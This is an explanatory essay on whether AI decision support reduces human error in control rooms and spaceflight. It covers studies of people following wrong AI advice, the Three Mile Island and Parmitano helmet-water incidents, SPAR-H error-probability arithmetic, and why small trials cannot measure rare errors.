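But the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% were correct after this step, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not significant. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again improved the first judgements, but the wrong advice again removed the gain.

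In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's mistake and 58 gave the correct rating, so the other 67 chose "medium". Wrong advice mostly made people unsure of an answer they could have got right. An operator who became similarly unsure might delay or choose a half-measure, and a count of how often operators follow wrong advice would not include these cases.

Agudo and colleagues cite a more favourable result from an experiment about choosing healthier food, in which people who answered first were more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice. For operators, answering first takes time, so it suits diagnosing a slow leak better than a ten-second veto. Agudo and colleagues propose using the AI as a second opinion and having a third party resolve disagreements. In a control room, a supervisor could do this, but a lone IV crew member would have nobody to ask.

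### Giving people the context

People can judge advice better if they know the conditions in which the software fails. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* tested this in two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the entry angle, and some of these participants also had to answer questions about them. The rest saw none of this information. Everyone saw charts of the proposed landing, made a decision, received the software's recommendation and then decided again.

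In the first experiment the software was always right. In the second it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, a pattern participants had to discover for themselves. Those with more context were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with wrong advice, but their agreement fell only towards 40%, when the ideal was zero. Some of them may have reached the same wrong answer on their own, but everyone had judged before seeing the advice, so judging first did not fully protect them.

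The context made the task more demanding. It changed how often people followed wrong advice but did not significantly change how much they trusted the software, which is further evidence that trust and reliance are different.

The researchers present this as an effect of the order in which people see information. However, the comparison group never saw the context, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of having more information. People who saw no weather data could not have worked out that the software failed in certain weather. The result supports showing operators the data that indicate when the software is unreliable. The participants had no time limit and no experience of the job, so it is unclear whether busy operators would use that data.

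### When the advice comes from a language model

A language model can present a wrong recommendation as confidently as a right one, with reasons that fit the wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which fluent help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned very little. Operators may therefore feel well informed when they are least able to catch a mistake. GAIN-AI's instruction cards carry this risk because its model detected single faults far more reliably than it chose the right action.

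Developers often try to solve this problem by having the model cite its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such an assistant, CORA, with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

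The sources had a strong influence on whether doctors changed their minds:

| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported CORA | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported a wrong one. The sample is small, and some doctors may have found a source convincing because they already found the answer convincing. Researchers could test this by randomly varying which sources accompany the same wrong answer.

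Even so, these were qualified people with time to read and sources to help them check. Astronauts using RASAGE, which also links its advice to documents, would often have less time and expertise. A link to a real flight rule shows only that the rule exists, so the operator still has to work out whether it applies to the current fault. Ordinary software could help by displaying the rule's conditions next to the live readings.

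CORA's answers in this study came from Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model than the best available in late 2026. A stronger model should give fewer wrong answers, which would usually help, but operators would also have fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

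## Human error: what it is and whether support reduces it

An action or omission counts as human error only against some standard, such as the rules or the outcome. A controller who continues a spacewalk in line with every flight rule may still have made a fatal error if judged by the outcome. Investigators often don't state the standard they use, which makes it hard to tell what they are blaming anyone for. More than one person may also have made an error. When an operator damages a plant by following bad advice from software, the operator has made an error, but the software's designer may have made one too.

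### Slips, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason, in his 1990 book *Human Error*, sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. An IV crew member who tracks a spacewalk could commit all of the main types:

- A slip is a good plan that someone carries out wrongly. The operator means to tick off step 6 but ticks step 7. Reason called a failure of memory, such as forgetting to tick anything, a lapse.
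- A mistake is a bad plan that someone carries out as intended. The operator allows 10 minutes for a walk back that takes 30.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. The operator knows that a second person must check the margin, but skips the check to save time.

Slips, mistakes and violations need different remedies. A confirmation prompt can catch a slip, and better information can prevent a mistake. Neither does much about a violation by someone who knows the rule and thinks it is worth breaking, but a looser schedule or a better rule may help.

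The record of an event often does not show which type of error occurred. An operator may leave a valve open because they forgot it, because they thought it should be open, or because they do not have time to close it. The plant's log looks the same in all three cases, so a designer cannot determine what to fix from a count of open valves.

### A cause to count or a verdict to explain

Engineers who estimate the safety of nuclear plants usually treat human error as a cause of accidents, one they can count and reduce. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, write that human error causes roughly 50% to 80% of incidents in high-risk industries. On this view, people fail at rates that depend on conditions such as stress, training and display quality, and researchers can measure those rates and improve the conditions.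 This view doesn't require blaming anyone, and Xiao and colleagues want to look beneath visible errors to causes such as workload.

David Woods, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker hold that "human error" is a judgment people make after the event, often about a badly designed system. Operators usually do what makes sense to them, given what they know, what they are trying to achieve and where they are looking. Someone who knows the outcome can pick out the action that would have prevented the accident and call its omission an error. These critics argue that finding an error should begin an investigation into why the operator's choice seemed reasonable.

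The dispute matters because the figure of 50% to 80% depends heavily on how far back investigators trace the causes of an accident. If a confusing display misleads an operator, an investigator who stops at the operator will record a human error, and one who goes further will record a design fault. One who goes further still will trace that fault to the designer, which makes it a human error again. This is a good objection to accident statistics but a weaker one to laboratory counts, because researchers can define errors, such as sealing the wrong module, before a simulation starts.

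### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to reduce it, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

A light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. For example, the pipe beyond the valve was hot, but they expected that because the valve had been leaking before the accident. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, so they concluded that the system had too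 much water and cut back the emergency supply.

The Commission wrote that the operators "made some improper decisions" and turned a minor incident into an accident, which fits the first view, but it also found that poor training had left them unprepared, which fits the second. An earlier event helps to separate the two. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. When two crews make the same mistake, design and training are likely causes. But the Ohio crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, which suggests that operators' actions still made a difference, although the comparison is loose because their reactor was running at low power.

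Decision support software that used the same signal as the light would have reported that the valve was closed and based its advice on that. To help, it would have needed to distinguish the command sent to the valve from the valve's actual position, which it could have measured with a sensor or inferred from the falling pressure and the hot pipe. It would also have needed a model of how the system behaves when its water boils, because steam was keeping the level in the pressuriser high while the reactor lost water.

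### Water in a spacesuit helmet

On 9 July 2013, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano finished a spacewalk outside the space station and noticed water in his helmet, almost half a litre according to *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (Hansen, 2019). The team assumed his drink bag had leaked and replaced it. A week later, about 44 minutes into his next spacewalk, Parmitano felt water on the back of his head. It spread over his eyes, nose and ears, and he had to feel his way back to the airlock along his safety tether. Almost 1.4 litres had entered the helmet. Contamination had blocked small holes in a water separator in the suit's backpack, so cooling water had spilled into the air supply.

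In NASA's *EVA 23 Suit Water Intrusion*, the investigation board chaired by Hansen listed as a direct cause that nobody ended the spacewalk when Parmitano first reported water. The decision to end it took about 23 minutes. The board also believed that Parmitano and the flight controllers performed well given what they knew. These findings are compatible because the team's actions fell short of what the hazard required, but not of what a competent team could have done with the same knowledge. The first finding led the board to recommend a rule for responding to water in a helmet, and the second directed attention to why the team's knowledge was wrong.

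Many people at NASA believed drink bags leaked, although the board found no clear reason for this belief. The team also thought that water from the air supply would cling to the helmet rather than the astronaut's head, and that a large amount would stall the suit's fan, as it had on Earth. A running fan therefore seemed to rule out the true explanation, and the controllers had the right information but could not explain it. Universe Today quotes three messages in which Parmitano doubted the bag was the source, although in another he called it his only guess.

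The verdict view explains those 23 minutes well. The counting view is more useful for the years before, when small amounts of water had appeared in helmets without causing serious harm and staff came to regard them as normal. The board recommended that NASA document and investigate every such case. A record of these cases could have shown that half a litre was far outside the usual range, though it would not have identified the blocked separator.

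An assistant like Daphne-AT, which compares readings with known faults, would probably have repeated the misdiagnosis, because nobody had anticipated this fault. A better tool would have needed data on the limits of the drink bag, which holds up to 32 ounces (about 0.95 litres) and could not have supplied all the water that leaked during the second spacewalk. But nobody could measure that water while Parmitano was outside, and the half litre that leaked during the first spacewalk would have fitted in the bag. After the first leak, the most useful advice might have been to measure how much water the bag still contained.

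The tool would also have needed more frequent data, because controllers received the suit's readings only once every two minutes. In August 2013, engineers ran the faulty suit inside the station and recorded ten readings a second. The fan's speed began to fall steeply just after 13:39, and the crew saw water in the helmet at about 13:42. At the normal rate, controllers would have received only one or two readings in those three minutes. The drop might be less obvious on a spacewalk, however, because the fan works harder in the denser air inside the station.

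NASA's main precautions, listed by Hansen, were simple: an absorbent pad, a snorkel for breathing if the helmet fills, and a procedure for responding to water. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Investigating Another Water Intrusion into Spacesuit During EVA* describes a later spacewalk, in January 2016, that ended early after Tim Kopra reported a small bubble of water and a wet pad. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that a clear sign and an agreed response can partly substitute for a diagnosis.

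### Putting a number on error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that an operator will fail at a task. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst starts with a base probability and applies multipliers for the conditions. Boring and Blackman explain that the multipliers typically represent normal, degraded and severely degraded performance.

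In SPAR-H, the base probability of error is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) links the action figure to slips and lapses in simple acts such as pressing a button. Diagnosis covers the steps from interpreting readings to deciding what to do, so most mistakes count as diagnosis errors. Violations have no base probability of their own.

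There are eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, interface quality, fitness for duty, and work processes. The regulator's 2005 manual gives these multipliers for diagnosis, among others:

| Factor | Normal | Worse | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 1 | 2 (high) | 5 (extreme) |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 (moderate) | 5 (high) |
| Interface | 1 | 10 (poor) | 50 (missing or misleading) |
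| Training and experience | 1 | 10 (low) | – |

Suppose an operator has to recognise that a relief valve is stuck open and then close a backup valve. Stress is high (×2), the diagnosis is moderately complex (×2) and the display is poor (×10). Together these multiply the base probability of a wrong diagnosis, 0.01, by 40, which raises it to 0.40.

Multiplying several bad factors can give a probability above 1, so the manual requires a correction when there are three or more. If *p* is the base probability and *M* the combined multiplier, the corrected probability is

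*pM* ÷ [*p*(*M* − 1) + 1] = 0.40 ÷ (0.39 + 1) = 0.29

For the action, only stress is worse than normal, which gives 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so the total probability of failure is still about 0.29.

Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the result would otherwise exceed 1, so they would leave the answer at 0.40. They also warn against counting the same influence twice. If the operator is stressed only because the problem is complex, the analyst should drop one of those factors, which reduces the answer to about 0.20. So three careful analysts could report 0.20, 0.29 and 0.40 for the same operator and valve.

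If a better display raises the interface's rating from poor to normal, only two bad factors remain and the calculated error probability falls from 0.29 to about 0.04. This drop is not evidence that the display works, because it comes from the manual's assumption that a poor interface multiplies errors by ten.

SPAR-H also accounts for errors that share a cause. Suppose an operator and a second checker would each miss a fault 4% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04). But they may both misunderstand the situation in the same way. If their errors are highly dependent, the manual raises the second person's probability of error, once the first has missed the fault, to (1 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.52. Both then miss it 2.1% of the time, 13 times as often. The same reasoning applies when the second checker is software.

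### Objections to the numbers

Xiao and colleagues point out that most of these methods rely on experts' estimates rather than observed errors. Amazu and colleagues add that the methods take several steps and provide no objective data about the particular situation. Chen and colleagues object that the methods treat an action as a static event, although an operator's understanding changes from minute to minute.

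The NRC has developed a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which it describes as dividing an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. This gives analysts more detail about where a person might fail, but they still have to decide how much each condition changes the probability of failure. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for that part of the method, which suggests that the question is not settled.

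The verdict view also raises the objection that analysts can include only the problems they know about. An analyst looking back at Three Mile Island would rate the interface as misleading (50) and training as low (10). With the correction, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.83, which suggests that most crews would have failed. An analyst in 1978 who knew about the poor training but not the light's flaw would have rated the interface as normal and calculated 0.10.

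The method is easier to defend as a way to set priorities. In the stuck-valve example, all three analysts would find that the display contributes more than any other factor, even though they disagree about the total. A plant with money for one improvement could reasonably start with the display.

### Does support reduce error?

Advocates of decision support usually argue, in some form, that operators make errors because information is missing or they misread it. They conclude that the tool reduces errors because it supplies the right information, the operator uses it well, and the tool adds no worse errors.

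The first premise is only partly true. NASA's board found five root causes for the helmet incident. Three were false or careless beliefs about drink bags, how water behaves in weightlessness, and small leaks. The other two concerned priorities: staff felt that requests for astronauts' time were likely to be denied unless the work was scientific, and controllers were reluctant to start a formal investigation because of the effort involved. A better display would not have made it easier for them to act on what they already knew about the water, though software that made problems quick to report might have.

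A tool's ability to supply the right information depends on its sensors and on what its designers anticipated. The light at Three Mile Island and the silent alarms in the 2003 blackout both failed to give operators that information. It is safest to assume a tool can supply it when the faults are familiar and the equipment is well instrumented, but a printed chart may work as well in those cases.

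Some laboratory results support the third premise, including those for Daphne-AT and for the easier faults in the formaldehyde plant. The results from the alarm flood and the evidence of automation bias count against it. Good information can also fail to change a decision when no software is involved, as happened with Parmitano's messages about the drink bag.

Decision support can also introduce problems of its own. The light at Three Mile Island was an aid that the plant installed after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. Nobody can know whether the operators would have checked the valve sooner without the light, but it gave them a reason not to. Chen and colleagues list complacency, the out-of-the-loop problem and mode confusion among the problems that automation can introduce. Mode confusion means that the operator misunderstands what the automation is currently doing, for example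 by thinking that software is only monitoring a valve when it is controlling it.

A tool can help even if the premises are only partly true, but each shortfall further reduces the benefit. Suppose operators make 100 errors in 10,000 faults, and 70% of the errors come from missing or misread information. If the tool has the right information in 80% of those cases, and operators use it well in 75% of the cases where it does, it prevents 42 errors (100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). If it also causes 10 new ones, the total is 68, a 32% reduction. That would be worthwhile if the new errors were minor, but not if one could destroy the plant.

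### Why small studies cannot settle rare errors

Suppose a team tests its software in 60 simulated faults and sees no serious errors. If the true error rate were 5%, or one error in every 20 faults, the chance of seeing none in 60 trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The result is only just compatible with a rate that high. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 12 operators handled five faults each, the evidence would be weaker, because an operator who misunderstands the software may repeat the same error.

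Whaley and colleagues expect typical error probabilities after something has gone wrong at a plant to lie between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. Sixty trials provide some information about the top of that range but almost none about the bottom. Xiao and colleagues note that researchers may need up to 1,000 data points to see one error with a probability of 1 in 1,000. That is optimistic, because 1,000 trials have only a 63% chance of including such an error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 trials with no errors.

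Comparing error rates with and without a tool is even harder. A study would need about 23,500 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2 errors in 1,000 trials to 1 in 1,000. At 15 minutes a trial, one simulator running 40 hours a week would take more than five years to complete all the trials.

Planting wrong advice in trials gives researchers more errors to count than waiting for rare errors to occur naturally, which makes their estimates far more precise. Suppose operators miss 18 of 60 planted errors, or 30%, and separate tests show that the software gives wrong advice once in 500 uses. Operators would follow wrong advice about 6 times in 10,000 uses (0.30 ÷ 500). With only 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 20% to 43%, so the estimate ranges from about 4 to 9 in 10,000.

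The estimate is probably too low because people are more alert to errors in a laboratory than on a routine shift. The software's error rate is also based only on faults its testers thought to include, and nobody would have thought to include a blocked water separator before July 2013.
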